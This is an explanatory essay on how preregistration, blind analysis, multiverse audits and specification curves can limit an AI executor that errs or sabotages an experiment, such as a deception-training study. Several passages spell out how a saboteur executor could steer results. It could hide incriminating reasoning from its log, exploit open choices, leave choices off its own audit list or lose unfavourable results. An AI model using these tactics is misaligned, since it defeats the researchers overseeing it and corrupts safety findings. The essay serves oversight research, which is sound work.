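Checks that look for bad intent would miss honest errors, and they are also becoming less reliable against sabotage. OpenAI measured how well models can follow instructions about their written reasoning, such as avoiding certain words. For reasoning of moderate length, GPT-6 Astra succeeded 60.9% of the time and GPT-5.6 Sol 16.1%. A model with that much control may be able to keep an incriminating reason out of its log.

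Closing or auditing the open choices works even when the executor's motive is unknown. For example, if the plan names the judge, neither a careless executor nor a saboteur can pick a lenient one.

Motive still affects how well these defences work. When a planner settles one choice, a saboteur can switch to the choices still open, whereas a careless executor's other errors don't change. Even if the agents are honest, copies of one model that write the plan, carry it out and list the alternatives for the audit may all overlook the same choice.

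## Closing choices before the experiment runs

A planner can take a choice away from the executor in several ways, and the best one depends on how much the planner knows before the experiment starts.

### Fixed values, rules and defaults

The simplest way to close a choice is to write a value into the plan, such as the exact version of the judge or a temperature of 0. The executor then can't choose anything else without breaking the plan. But a fixed value can become unusable, for example because the developer withdraws the judge or because the judge refuses to label most of the answers, as Mythos Preview did under the tighter definition. A fixed value also keeps any bias that the planner, or an executor that helped write the plan, built into it.

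The plan can give a rule for events that the planner can foresee. Kahan and colleagues call a rule deterministic if any two people who follow it are guaranteed to get the same result. For example, the rule in a clinical trial might be to analyse only the complete cases if 5% or fewer of the outcomes are missing, and otherwise to use multiple imputation, which replaces each missing value with several plausible estimates. In Vaccaro's example for AI models, the researcher lengthens the context by 500 tokens (word fragments) if accuracy in a pilot is below 20%, and takes harder questions from a backup set if it is above 90%.

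In Gelman and Loken's terms, an analysis under such a rule still depends on the data. But the form of that dependence is now known, so a statistician can simulate the whole procedure, including the rule, and measure how often it produces a false positive. This is worth doing, because Kahan and colleagues warn that some deterministic rules, such as keeping only significant control variables, still give biased estimates or incorrect standard errors. An executor may also be able to influence whatever triggers the rule. For example, if it sets the limit on answer length, it can push the share of unreadable answers above or below 5%.

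No planner foresees everything. *"Post" Pre-Analysis Plans* (2025) mentions a project whose researchers registered ten additional plans, totalling 368 pages, to cover new outcomes in follow-up papers. In *Standard Operating Procedures*, Lin and Green (2016) propose a less laborious approach, a standing document of default practices for issues that the plan did not anticipate.

The Green Lab, Donald Green's research group at Columbia University, publishes such a document. Its defaults apply only to choices that a plan doesn't specify. If 10% or less of a control variable's values are missing, the researchers replace them with the overall average. If more are missing, they replace them with a constant and add a variable that marks which values were missing. The document also gives the random seed for the standard significance test. A laboratory that tests AI models could write similar defaults,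 such as using the last checkpoint or retrying a blank answer once.

The Green Lab revises its document over time and asks anyone who refers to it to note the version and date. Recording these matters more with an AI executor, because an executor that could edit the defaults or pick which version applies would regain the choices the defaults were meant to remove.

When a new source of background data turns up after the experiment has begun, the Green Lab consults a "blind jury" of colleagues. The jurors don't see the estimated effects or anything that suggests which way a decision would move the estimates. They say which variables they would have included if the data had been available before the plan was registered. A planner could use the same procedure for any surprise, as long as the executor doesn't write the jury's briefing.

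### Code, hidden labels and random draws

Written descriptions of a method leave gaps that their authors don't notice. Kahan and colleagues suggest that planners write the analysis code in advance and test it on simulated data. A planner who can't write the code probably hasn't specified the analysis well enough. The Green Lab runs its analyses on mock outcomes before it has the real ones, which can reveal that a planned model has too many variables for its standard errors to be calculated. If the researchers discovered this only after seeing the real outcomes, they would have to choose which variables to drop while knowing how each choice changed the result.

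*Preregistration Does Not Improve the Transparent Evaluation of Severity in Popper's Philosophy* (Rubin, 2025) describes a proposal to go further by including machine-readable code in plans to analyse the data and evaluate the results automatically. In the safety experiment, such code could take the two sets of answers and print a verdict, which would also settle how to reach a verdict from several estimates. However, the code settles only the steps it performs. It can't verify that the executor trained the model properly or collected the answers under fair conditions. Simulated data may also lack the oddities that cause trouble in real data.

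Another defence is to hide which condition each observation came from until the executor has settled its choices. MacCoun and Perlmutter argued in *Blind analysis* (2015) that more fields should adopt this kind of practice, which is common in particle physics. In the safety experiment, someone else would remove the labels "trained" and "untrained", and the executor would choose the cut-off and the rule for unreadable answers before the labels were restored.

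The planner should mix the answers from all the arms together without labels, so that the executor can't calculate any difference between the arms. Renaming the arms "A" and "B" hides the direction of the difference but not its size, so an executor aiming for a null result could still try several specifications and keep the one with the smallest difference. Even with the answers mixed, the executor may recognise the trained model's style, or predict which judge will make the difference harder to detect.

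If several options are equally good, the plan can list them and require that one be picked by random number. The executor then has no control over the choice, even if it can predict the effect of every option. The number has to come from a source that the executor can't influence or consult twice, such as a public lottery drawn after the plan is recorded.

Choosing options at random adds variance. In the safety experiment, choosing all seven at random adds 6 to the variance of the difference, which is already 4 from sampling. This raises the standard deviation from 2 points to √10, or about 3.2. Averaging the results of ten independently drawn specifications would reduce it to about 2.1. Random choice also doesn't correct a biased list of options. If two of the three listed judges are lenient, the draw will usually pick a lenient one.

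### Pre-SPEC as a checklist

Kahan and colleagues' framework for clinical trials, Pre-SPEC, combines several of these methods. Its name abbreviates five requirements:

- **Pre-specify** the analysis before recruitment begins.
- Name a **single** primary analysis, and label any others as secondary.
- **Plan** every aspect, including at least which participants to analyse, the statistical model, the control variables and the handling of missing data.
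- Give **enough** detail for an outsider to carry out the analysis, ideally as code.
- Make any **choices** that depend on the data by deterministic rules.

To show how this works, Kahan and colleagues rewrote the protocol that told investigators to keep "quasi-significant" variables. The new version names the exact form of the model, includes every participant with at least one follow-up measurement and adds two commands for the statistics program. It has no rule for deciding which variables to keep or whether to transform the outcome, because they thought neither decision was needed. Using a method that works whatever the data look like is simpler than writing a rule, so the investigators keep all the variables they used to balance the groups and leave the outcome as it is.

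The same checklist can close three of the seven choices in the safety experiment: the judge model, how to count unreadable answers, and the checkpoint. The experiment has no recruitment, so the deadline for these choices becomes the start of training. The planner also has to pick an estimand, which could be the share of all 1,000 scenarios in which the model gives a readable, deceptive answer. Unreadable answers would then count as not deceptive. Another planner might prefer a different estimand.

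| Choice | Primary analysis | If something goes wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Judge model | The large model from another developer, identified by its exact version | If more than 5% of readable answers have no valid score after one retry, a named second judge scores every answer in both arms |
| Unreadable answers | Count as not deceptive; the supplied extraction code decides which answers are unreadable | If the unreadable share differs between the arms by more than 2 points, add a secondary result that counts them as deceptive |
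| Checkpoint | The last one, after a fixed number of training steps | If training crashes, restart once with the next seed on a list; after a second crash, report that the experiment failed |

These entries reduce the number of specifications from 432 to 16. If the three chosen options neither raise nor lower the difference, only one of the 16 fails to show the benefit, so an honest executor choosing at random would miss it about 6% of the time, down from 16%. A steering executor could still use the four open choices to cut the difference from 6 points to 2, which isn't significant. Closing some of the choices therefore helps much more against accidents than against sabotage. The planner could close those four with a sentence each, but only if someone notices that they are open.

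### Testing a plan for gaps

A planner can find open choices by giving the plan and the same data to several independent agents and comparing their results. If the plan settles everything, the results should match. If they don't, the planner can find where the agents' methods diverged, close those choices and repeat the test. Running the test on simulated or pilot data avoids revealing the real result.

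Bertran and colleagues tried something similar with one human team's analysis from the football referee project. They gave AI analysts the team's documented specification and let them depart from it where they thought it was warranted. The agents' estimates clustered around the team's original figure, and the choices the documentation left out didn't change the conclusion. Bertran and colleagues infer that this specification left little room for different results. They suggest that if results do vary widely, the test would show which details to add to the specification, such as the control variables, the treatment of outliers or how standard errors are calculated.

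That example may be too favourable. The referee data and the published findings are well known, and in pilot runs some agents recalled findings from their training data instead of analysing the dataset. Some estimates could have been biased toward values the agents remembered. Without the original code, Alizadeh and colleagues' agents almost never matched an estimate exactly.

Agreement between agents can also mislead, because copies of one model may all fill a gap in the same way and make an open choice look closed. Using models from different developers should help, though they may fill gaps the same way too. A small sample can also miss disagreement. If nine in ten agents would pick the same option, ten agents will all pick it about 35% of the time.

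A larger problem is that results from honest agents vary only by accident, while a saboteur would look for the choices that give extreme results. A better test would be to tell some agents to push the result up and others to push it down, all without breaking the plan. The gap between the two groups would be a direct estimate of how far an agent could steer the result within the plan, although it would be too low if the agents steered badly.

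### Preregistering for a model that doesn't exist yet

Preregistration works best when the data don't exist yet. In experiments that use language models, a researcher can usually produce the data in minutes, try many prompts in private and then register the one that worked. In Vaccaro's template, researchers are asked to disclose how many prompts and models they tried beforehand, but Vaccaro concedes that dishonest researchers can lie.

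*Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM* (Thomas, Gligorić and Shah, 2026) proposes a way to make the private search less useful. The researcher develops the procedure on current models, then registers it with a description of which future models are eligible. The main analysis uses the first eligible model released after registration. The description has to be precise enough for an outsider to apply, so the paper recommends naming model families and setting limits on price, benchmark scores and the share of invalid outputs. It should also include a rule for what to do if a developer launches a new family.

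Thomas and colleagues tested the idea on two tasks in which any positive finding had to be false. In one, models judged whether 100 peer reviews from 2020, before language models were widely available, were written by AI. In the other, models read 100 pairs of food diaries from consecutive days and judged which day had fewer calories. No diet or treatment began between the two days, so the second day should have fewer calories about half the time. They ran 11 configurations, which varied the prompt, the randomness settings and the number of items per query, on models from four developers. A configuration counted as a successful manipulation if it labelled at least 3% of the reviews as AI-written, or the second day as lower in calories in at least 53% of pairs.

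In the review task, 17 of the 23 successful manipulations (74%) failed on the next model, as did 32 of 44 (73%) in the food task. Most of these comparisons used models that were already available, but Thomas and colleagues also followed their own protocol. They registered the experiment on 25 March 2026, and Grok 4.20 became the first eligible model six days later. Six of the seven configurations that had worked on the previous model failed on Grok 4.20.

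A researcher might instead register whichever configuration had worked best or most often so far. The protocol still stopped at least 60% of manipulations then, and at least 50% when all the models came from one developer, though some of those groups were small. It also didn't make real effects harder to find. When Thomas and colleagues selected food diaries so that the second day really was lower more often, the next model confirmed the effect about as often as the same model did when rerun. The median wait for a new model was about ten days.

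In the food task, 24% of all valid results crossed the threshold, and 27% of the successful manipulations worked again on the next model. A configuration that had worked once was hardly more likely than any other to work next time, which suggests that most of the successes were luck. Testing on a new model exposes luck well, but so would testing on fresh data. In the review task, however, 12% of all valid results crossed the threshold, while 26% of the successful manipulations worked again on the next model, so some of those configurations apparently did push different models in the same direction.

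The protocol therefore works best against an executor that searches by trial and error, and less well against one that knows why a configuration works. It would suit the judge in the safety experiment, since any competent judge will do, but it can't replace the model whose honesty is being tested. A replacement judge may also share the previous judge's preferences, as the five Claude judges in Lynch and colleagues' experiment seemed to.

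### Plans when the analyst wants a particular answer

The economics paper *Optimal Pre-Analysis Plans* (Kasy and Spiess, 2022) examines what a plan can achieve when the person doing the analysis and the person relying on it want different things. It models a game between a decision-maker, such as a drug regulator, and an analyst, such as the drug's manufacturer. The analyst always prefers a higher value of the decision, for example a higher chance of approval. The analyst can leave out results but can't falsify them. Because the decision-maker doesn't know which results the analyst has, the analyst can omit a bad result and pretend that the study behind it never took place.

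The game has four steps:

1. The decision-maker commits to a rule for turning reports into decisions.
2. The analyst, who may have private expertise, sends a message before seeing any data. This message is the plan.
3. The analyst sees the available results, a set *J*, and reports a subset *I*.
4. The decision-maker applies the rule to the message and the reported results.

Their example is a treatment tested at two sites. The decision-maker wants to know whether the treatment's effect, θ, is above zero. The first site produces a result with probability 0.9 and the second with probability 0.5, and each result is an estimate of θ with a standard error of 1. Only the analyst knows which sites produced results.

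A naive decision-maker tests whatever the analyst reports, so the analyst leaves out the weaker site whenever this helps. With ten sites, the naive test finds a nonexistent effect close to 50% of the time instead of 5%. A very cautious decision-maker could insist on seeing results from both sites. This prevents false positives, but both results exist only 45% of the time, so the test would miss even an enormous effect the other 55% of the time. The decision-maker could also rely only on the first site, which wastes the second.

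With a plan, the analyst states beforehand which sites will have results. The decision-maker combines the results from exactly those sites and can find an effect only if the analyst reports all of them. The false-positive rate is exactly 5%, and the test detects real effects considerably more often than the best test without a plan. The analyst has no reason to lie, because declaring a site that won't have results would make a positive finding impossible, and leaving out one that will would throw away useful data.

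The main theorem gives two conditions that a decision rule must meet to work at all with such an analyst. The analyst must not expect to gain by misrepresenting its private knowledge in the plan, and reporting more results must never make the decision worse for the analyst. In symbols, the second condition is a(π, *X_I*, *I*) ≤ a(π, *X_J*, *J*) for every subset *I* of *J*, where a is the decision, π is the analyst's private knowledge and *X* is the data. For hypothesis tests, Kasy and Spiess show that the best such rule lets the analyst choose any valid test in advance, then applies that test while assuming the worst about every result the analyst leaves out.

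Closing choices in advance would be unnecessary if one person with consistent preferences planned and carried out the whole experiment, because that person would have no reason to cheat themselves. In *Rationalizing pre-analysis plans*, an earlier version of their paper, Kasy and Spiess conclude that plans are the best solution when the analyst has many degrees of freedom and communication is difficult. Both conditions apply when an AI executor makes hundreds of small decisions for a busy planner.

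The theory gives a planner a reason to consult the executor without trusting it. The executor may know which checkpoint or prompt works best, and it can propose one from a set the planner has approved, before the data exist. The theory also implies that a missing result should count against the executor.

This second idea relies on the model's assumption that everyone knows which answer the analyst wants. If the planner treats missing results in the safety experiment as evidence that the training doesn't work, that would stop an executor from exaggerating the benefit, but an executor that wanted to hide the benefit could do so by losing some results. When the executor's preference is unknown, a missing result should void the experiment, and someone else should repeat it. The planner may also be able to avoid the problem, since Kasy and Spiess point out that a decision-maker who knows which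 results exist can demand them all. A complete log kept outside the executor's control would show the planner which results exist.

The model rules out falsified data. It also takes the quality of the data as given, so it doesn't cover an executor that picks an unreliable judge and then reports every result.

### Whether plans work in practice

Researchers often depart from their plans. Claesen and colleagues (2021), in *Comparing dream to reality*, checked 27 preregistered studies in a leading psychology journal and found deviations in all but two. In nine of those 25 studies, the researchers disclosed none of the deviations. Kahan and colleagues report that undisclosed changes are common in clinical trials too.

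*Protecting against researcher bias in secondary data analysis* summarises evidence that preregistered studies report more null results and smaller effects, and that other researchers replicate them more often. One would expect these differences if plans limit steering. But researchers usually choose whether to preregister, and careful researchers may be more likely to do so.

In *Do Preregistration and Preanalysis Plans Reduce p-Hacking and Publication Bias?*, Brodeur, Cook and colleagues (2024) looked for p-hacking more directly, using 15,992 test statistics from randomised trials in leading economics journals. Preregistered trials showed no meaningful difference from the others overall, but those with a complete analysis plan showed significantly less p-hacking. Self-selection could explain some of this too. Still, the result fits Bakker and colleagues' finding that most registered plans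 leave important choices open, since registering a vague plan doesn't close those choices.

All of this evidence concerns people, who usually want a positive result. If an AI executor wanted a null result, seeing more null results would not be reassuring.

Rubin objects to plans that researchers may adjust, which supporters describe as "a plan, not a prison". The objection uses the philosopher Deborah Mayo's idea of a severe test, one that a hypothesis would probably fail if it were false. To judge a test's severity, one has to know how often the whole procedure would give a false positive over many repetitions. If researchers may change the analysis whenever the data reveal a problem, different samples would prompt different changes, and nobody can list them all. The false-positive rate is then inflated by an unknown amount, and Rubin concludes that such a plan makes a test's severity no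 easier to judge than it would be with no plan.

Defenders reply that specific, dated plans do allow more severe tests, as *Improving statistical reporting in psychology* argues, and that sticking to a plan that turned out to be wrong has drawbacks of its own. Vaccaro accepts deviations that researchers disclose and justify, and Kahan and colleagues say their framework isn't meant to force anyone to keep an analysis that no longer seems appropriate.

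Both sides have a point, and the Green Lab's practice largely reconciles them. The lab always reports the estimate from the planned method, labelled as such, even when it also reports alternatives. If the planned method was valid, the planned result keeps its known error rate, and Rubin's objection applies only to the alternatives. With an AI executor, the planner should also give the decision to deviate to someone other than the executor who hasn't seen the results. Otherwise a saboteur could wait for an unfavourable result and then find a flaw in the plan to justify deviating.

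Rubin (2020) argues in an earlier paper, *Does Preregistration Improve the Credibility of Research Findings?*, that readers don't need to know what researchers originally planned. They can judge a study by its stated reasons, its public data and code, and evidence that its conclusion holds under other reasonable analyses. Stated reasons are weak protection against an AI executor, because Miao and colleagues' reviewers passed most of the reports from agents on both sides of a question. Public data and code would let somebody else run the alternatives. But as Thomas and colleagues point out, the choice of which alternatives to run and report is also open, so an executor that makes this choice can select the ones that support the conclusion it favors.

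## Listing the permitted alternatives for a multiverse analysis

When a plan leaves choices open, an auditor can still run the alternatives and see how much the result changes. Steegen et al. (2016) named this method in *Increasing Transparency Through a Multiverse Analysis*. But the auditor runs only the listed alternatives, so whoever writes the list has a lot of control over what the auditor finds.

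### Building the list

Steegen et al. demonstrated the method on one of the two menstrual cycle studies that Gelman and Loken discuss. In that study, Kristina Durante and her colleagues had reported that at fertile times of the month, single women were less religious and women in relationships were more religious. They found this pattern in a sample of 275 women and again in a sample of 502.

Before Durante's team could test anything, they had to turn the women's answers into a dataset. Steegen et al. identified five choices in that step and listed the options for each. Where possible, they took options that Durante and her collaborators had used in other papers, so that Durante's team would have little ground to object to them.

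| Choice | Options | What the original study did |
|---|---|---|
| Which days count as high and low fertility | 5 | Days 7–14 and days 17–25 |
| How to estimate the start of the next period | 3 (2 in the first study) | Used the cycle length implied by the dates of the last two periods |
| Who counts as single | 3 | Included women who were dating or involved with one partner |
| Whether to exclude irregular cycles | 3 | Excluded nobody |
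| Whether to exclude women unsure of their dates | 2 | Excluded nobody |

Combining all the options gives 5 × 2 × 3 × 3 × 2 = 180 specifications for the first study and 270 for the second. Some of these are inconsistent. For example, it makes little sense to exclude women based on the cycle length they report and then estimate their next period using a length calculated from their dates. Steegen et al. removed 60 such combinations from each list, leaving 120 and 210.

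The effect on religiosity was significant in only 7 of the 120 specifications for the first study and 88 of the 210 for the second. The second study's results depended heavily on how women who were dating or involved with one partner were classified, since they could reasonably count as single, committed or neither. A clearer question about relationship status would have removed that choice and cut the lists to 40 and 70 specifications. The lists cover only choices in preparing the data, and adding alternative statistical models would have made them longer.

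Options that are sound separately can make a poor combination. *Multicurious*, a guide to multiverse analysis (Short, Breznau and colleagues, 2026), gives the example of removing outliers aggressively from a small sample and then fitting a complex model to what remains. It advises researchers to record every combination they exclude and why. It also recommends checking the combinations again for each reasonable order of the steps, because a combination can be sound in one order and unsound in another.

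The 432 specifications in the imaginary safety experiment contain no contradictions, but adding an option could create some. Suppose the planner adds a fourth judge that answers only "deceptive" or "not deceptive". Combining all the options would then give 576 specifications, 144 of them with the new judge. The cut-off score doesn't apply to that judge, so half of its 144 specifications duplicate the other half. Removing the duplicates leaves 504. If the planner left them in, the new judge's results would count twice in any average.

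*One Model Many Scores* (2024) applies the method to a machine-learning system that predicts who has public health insurance. Simson, Pfisterer and Kern listed choices in how to build and evaluate the system, then calculated measures of fairness and accuracy for every combination. The same model could get very different fairness scores depending on how it was evaluated, and they warn that somebody could use this to make a discriminating model look fair. An executor testing a model for dishonesty could similarly choose an evaluation that makes the model look honest.

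### Which alternatives belong on the list

Steegen et al. accept that any list is subjective. They recommend including all plausible options, even if some seem better than others, and would leave a choice fixed only when one option is clearly the best. Del Giudice and Gangestad (2021), in *A Traveler's Guide to the Multiverse*, argue that researchers following this approach have included too many options. They want researchers to use theory and evidence to decide, before looking at the results, whether the options for each choice should give the same answer.

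Options are equivalent if they measure the same thing about equally well, as two judges would if they agreed with human graders equally often. Picking one over the other is arbitrary, so both belong on the list.

Options are non-equivalent if one is known to be worse or answers a different question. For example, a judge that misses half the lies that human graders catch is a worse measure. An option can also be worse because it discards so much data that the estimate becomes imprecise. A deception rate among readable answers is a different quantity from a rate among all scenarios. Del Giudice and Gangestad would usually drop the worse option and analyse a different question separately.

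A planner might expect the last checkpoint to behave differently from the one with the best general ability, but not know which better represents the training method. Del Giudice and Gangestad would then examine the options separately and treat the analysis as exploratory. Listing them together would suggest that the difference between them is unimportant.

Published lists don't always make these distinctions. One study of teenagers' digital technology use and well-being measured well-being with thousands of combinations of questionnaire items. Del Giudice and Gangestad note that one of the questionnaires has 25 items and a reliability of about 0.80, so about 80% of the variation in its scores is signal and the rest is noise. They estimate the reliability of a single item at 0.14 and of four items together at 0.39. The study's list included more than 15,000 of these shortened measures.

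### How poor options hide a result

Specifications that include a poor option can quickly outnumber those that don't. Five choices with two options each give 2⁵ = 32 specifications. If one option is better for each choice, only one specification in 32 (3%) uses the better option every time. With three options per choice, one of them best, it is one in 243 (0.4%).

Such a list can hide a real effect. Suppose four specifications of the safety experiment use an accurate judge and all show a significant benefit of 6 points. Somebody then adds three judges that each mislabel a quarter of the answers at random, which halves the measured difference. The list now has 16 specifications, and 12 of them show a benefit of about 3 points that isn't significant. A reader who looks at the median, or at the share of significant results, will conclude that the benefit is fragile.

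Poor options can also widen the range until a steered result no longer stands out. The fully steered result of −1 point is the lowest of the original 432 specifications. Suppose someone adds a fourth judge and a third prompt template, each of which lowers the difference by 3 points, while the worst existing option lowers it by 1. There are then 864 specifications, the lowest difference is −5, and 54 specifications (6%) give −1 or less.

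Del Giudice and Gangestad demonstrated the first problem with simulated data on 300 people. They built in a direct effect of inflammation on depression of 0.20, on a scale where 1 would be a perfect relationship. They then mechanically combined 19 ways of measuring inflammation from four blood markers, 16 sets of control variables and four rules for outliers. The median effect across these 1,216 specifications was 0.01, and only 27% were significant, some in the wrong direction.

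Most of the trouble came from the control variables. In the simulation, both inflammation and depression cause fatigue. Adjusting for a shared consequence of two things distorts the relationship between them, so the half of the list that adjusted for fatigue tended to give negative effects. In a second attempt, Del Giudice and Gangestad supposed that the researchers didn't know whether fatigue was a consequence of depression or one of its causes. They wrote a separate list for each possibility and kept only options they considered equivalent: two combined measures of inflammation and three rules for outliers. The six specifications that left out fatigue all gave significant effects between 0.14 and 0.16, while the six that adjusted for it all gave effects close to zero.

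Twelve specifications were more useful than 1,216 because they showed that the answer depended on one question about fatigue. The demonstration favours its authors' case because they designed the data and knew which options were poor. They also had some stake in the debate, since other researchers had used a multiverse analysis to dispute one of their findings, but that doesn't affect the arithmetic of dilution.

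An audit of an AI executor may need both a list of all defensible specifications and a shorter list of equivalent ones. Short and colleagues call an option defensible if it would survive peer review as the only analysis, and they treat equivalence as a further, stricter test. For example, psychologists commonly score a task by either the share of correct answers or a measure that corrects for a tendency to say yes. Both are defensible, but they aren't equivalent because they measure different things. The full list shows how far an executor could have moved the result without breaking the plan, while the shorter list gives a better idea of what the result should have been. If an executor picks a weak but defensible judge, its result may look ordinary among the results from the full list but stand out among those from the shorter one.

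### Letting independent raters decide

Removing options from the list can also be a way to steer the result. Del Giudice and Gangestad consider the objection that researchers could use their framework to select the specifications that give the result they want. They reply that researchers would have to justify every decision in detail, with evidence or theory. This requirement may restrain people who have to defend their reasons to colleagues, but an AI executor could write a competent justification for almost any list.

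Heyman, Pronizius and colleagues, in *Crowdsourcing Multiverse Analyses*, propose giving the decision to independent experts. Their procedure has four steps:

1. The research team states the question and the purpose of the analysis. If the purpose is to test whether an effect is robust, the options should be as close to equivalent as possible.
2. The team collects options by going through published studies, surveying experts about how they would analyse such data, or both.
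3. The team sorts the options into choices, puts the steps in order and combines them into a preliminary list.
4. Experts mark each option as appropriate or inappropriate, or say that they don't know. They rank the appropriate ones and can change the order of the steps.

At the third step, the team lists every option that at least one paper or expert has mentioned, so it has to remove the poor ones at the fourth step. If the full list is too long to run, the team can run only each expert's preferred specification.

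Experts might want to see the data before recommending an analysis, for example to check a model's assumptions. Heyman and colleagues warn that seeing the data could bias their suggestions, and recommend giving them a similar existing dataset or an artificial one instead. This precaution matters even more in an audit, because a rater who knows that dropping one judge would make the executor's result look suspicious is no longer assessing only the judge's quality.

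This procedure makes it harder for one person to shape the list, but the research team still words the survey and merges the answers. Heyman and colleagues acknowledge that a few close colleagues may not represent the field. Experts can also agree on a bad convention, especially in a young field where everyone has copied the same few papers. In an audit, the executor shouldn't choose the raters or write the descriptions they read. AI raters would be cheaper than human raters, but a panel drawn from one developer's models could share a bias, as Lynch and colleagues' Claude judges did.

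### Choices that nobody listed

Experts can only rate options that somebody has thought of, and a prepared list can miss a lot. *ForkSCOPE* (Balaji, Yeltekin and Zheng, 2026) examined 207 analyses of the football referee data that Claude Sonnet 4.5 had produced for Bertran and colleagues, who had sorted the agents' decisions into 21 fixed categories. Of the 1,120 decisions extracted from these analyses, 33% didn't fit any category.

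The choices that Breznau and colleagues coded from human teams' finished work explained little of the variation in results. One possible reason is that some choices went unrecorded. Another is that choices interact, in which case even a complete list would predict little if each choice were considered separately.

ForkSCOPE attempts to build the list from what analysts did, without fixing the categories first. A language model divides each analysis script into lines that carry out a decision and lines that don't, such as those that load a file. It also divides the written report into claims and matches them to the decisions in the code. A decision that matches no claim is missing from the report.

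The model then groups decisions from different scripts. It treats two decisions as the same option if swapping them wouldn't change what the analysis did, and keeps doubtful cases separate. Two options are alternatives for the same choice if a competent analyst couldn't use both in one script. Otherwise, they belong to different choices. The system refers merges it can't settle to a person, who can check them against the original code.

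Balaji and colleagues applied ForkSCOPE to 204 of the AI analyses and 19 human ones from the original referee project. They found 3,946 decisions, about 18 per analysis, which they reduced to 777 options for 317 choices. Most of these choices came up in only a few analyses. Only 17 both came up in at least a quarter of the analyses and clearly divided the analysts. ForkSCOPE recovered at least 91% of the 11 decision points on Bertran and colleagues' curated list. However, 60% of the choices it found most often had no counterpart on that list, including several that came up in more than half of the analyses.

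Reports were a poor guide to these decisions. From the text alone, the system could recover about 64% of the decisions in the AI agents' code and 53% of those in the human teams' code. Some of the rest were described too loosely to recover, and about 7–9% of all decisions didn't appear in the report at all. The 7–9% figure is uncertain because it roughly doubled when a different Claude model read the reports, and Balaji and colleagues don't know which model was closer to the truth. Either way, an auditor who lists choices by reading only the executor's report will miss some that are visible in its code.

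A fuller list still didn't explain most of the disagreement. Balaji and colleagues could use 36 of the choices to predict about 29% of the variation in whether an analysis supported the hypothesis, but only 8% of the variation in the size of the estimated effect. How standard errors were calculated mattered most for whether an analysis supported the hypothesis. These choices weren't randomly assigned, so some of that influence may come from other decisions that tend to accompany them.

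The common choices on the list are more dependable than the rare ones. When Balaji and colleagues rebuilt the list from scratch, all 40 choices that had come up in more than ten analyses reappeared, but the total varied from about 281 to 317 on identical input. Three of the researchers also found that some entries bundled separate choices, such as which variables to include and how to transform them. Errors among rare choices may not matter much for describing how a field usually works, but they matter more in a search for sabotage, because an executor could steer the result through a choice that hardly anybody else makes.

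ForkSCOPE finds alternatives by comparing analyses, so it can't find any for a choice that copies of the same model all make the same way. Bertran and colleagues warn that AI analysts may share blind spots from their training data, and that nobody knows how much the analyses they explore overlap with those that people would try. Adding the 19 human analyses didn't change ForkSCOPE's list much, which is mildly encouraging, but they are few and all concern one dataset.

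### Who should write the list, and when

Bertran and colleagues describe selective construction of the multiverse as a persistent problem for the method. An executor that writes the list for its own audit could bias the audit just by leaving choices off. In the safety experiment, it could set the judge, the treatment of unreadable answers and the checkpoint so that each lowers the difference by 1 point, and omit all three choices from the list. The other four choices give 16 specifications, all of which use the three hidden settings. Their average difference is 3 points. If the executor reports a difference of 3 points, which isn't significant, five specifications on the list give a lower figure, five give a higher one and six give the same. The reported result would look typical in the audit, although the average over all seven choices is 6 points.

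An executor could also shape the list in less obvious ways, by striking out inconvenient combinations as incompatible or by splitting one favourable option into several that are nearly the same. For instance, five slightly different versions of a lenient judge's instructions would make lenience look like the norm.

The planner or a group of independent raters should therefore write the list, ideally before the experiment produces any results. Short and colleagues recommend preregistering the list, the procedure and reasons behind it, and the planned analysis of the results. A dated list prevents anyone from adding poor options later to rescue a suspicious result.

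The executor may know the software better than the planner does, so it could propose additions to the list before the run, as long as somebody else decides whether to accept them and it can't remove anything. After the run, the auditor can search the executor's code for choices missing from the list. People who haven't seen the results can then decide which alternatives to add, much as the Green Lab's blind jury decides about unexpected data. Balaji and colleagues had a similar concern in mind when they designed ForkSCOPE's viewer, which shows how much each choice contributes to the variation in results but hides the direction of each option's effect. The auditor should report results for both the original and extended lists, so that readers can see what the additions changed.

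### Choices that an auditor can't replay

Even a complete list is limited by what the experiment recorded. Steegen et al. had three ways to estimate a woman's next period but could use only two for the first study, because its researchers hadn't asked the women when they expected it. Heyman and colleagues leave study design and data collection out of their procedure, though they note that these also affect results. Many multiverse analyses use existing data, so it is too late to ask different questions or recruit different people.

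Experiments on AI models are easier to repeat, though some choices take more work to replay than others. In the safety experiment, an auditor with the saved answers can replay the four scoring choices without running the tested model again, but changing the temperature or the prompt requires access to the same version of the model. The auditor can try another checkpoint only if the executor kept it. Replaying a training choice, such as the learning rate or the random seed, would require training the model again.

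Some information may be permanently lost. A provider can withdraw a model, and an executor can delete checkpoints to save space or discard failed runs without recording the cause. If the executor wrote the test scenarios, the auditor can write others, but can recover the executor's rejected drafts only if they were logged. A planner who wants a useful audit should therefore require the executor to save every checkpoint, prompt, raw answer and failed run in storage it can't alter. If the planner can't arrange this for a particular choice, it is safer to settle that choice in the plan, because the auditor won't be able to find out later what results the alternatives would have given.

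## Specification curves and tests across all alternatives

Running every specification on an audit's list produces hundreds of results from the same data, and some of them disagree. A specification curve plots them all in one figure. Statistical tests can assess whether the results as a whole show a real effect and how unusual the executor's result is among them.

### Drawing and reading the curve

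*Specification Curve* (Simonsohn, Simmons and Nelson, 2015) demonstrated the plot on a dispute about hurricanes. A published study had claimed that hurricanes with feminine names kill more people, because people find them less threatening and take fewer precautions. Four critical letters then proposed other analyses in which the effect disappeared.

Simonsohn and colleagues identified five choices behind the claim: which storms to leave out, how to measure the femininity of a name, what to adjust for, which type of regression to use, and whether to expect more deaths from all feminine-named storms or mainly from the destructive ones. The reasonable combinations came to 1,728 specifications. Drawing the curve then takes three steps:

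1. Run every specification, or a random sample of a few thousand if there are too many, and express all the results in the same unit. Here the unit was extra deaths from a feminine name.
2. Plot the results from lowest to highest and highlight the significant ones.
3. Below each result, mark which option the specification used for each choice.

The upper part of the plot shows how far the results spread. The hurricane estimates ran from 1 death fewer to 12 deaths more, and 1,704 of the 1,728 were in the direction the original study predicted. However, only 37 were significant.

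The lower part shows which choices matter. If the marks for an option bunch at one end, specifications with that option tend to give low or high results, while evenly spread marks suggest that the option makes little difference. In the hurricane data, a negative estimate required an unusual combination of options. Someone who wanted a negative estimate could still have picked one of about twenty specifications, but the curve would have shown readers how rare these were.

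The original researchers and their critics disagreed about which analyses were valid. The specification curve made it unnecessary to settle that disagreement, because even with the original researchers' selection of storms and treatment of storm damage, changing almost any other arbitrary choice made the result non-significant.

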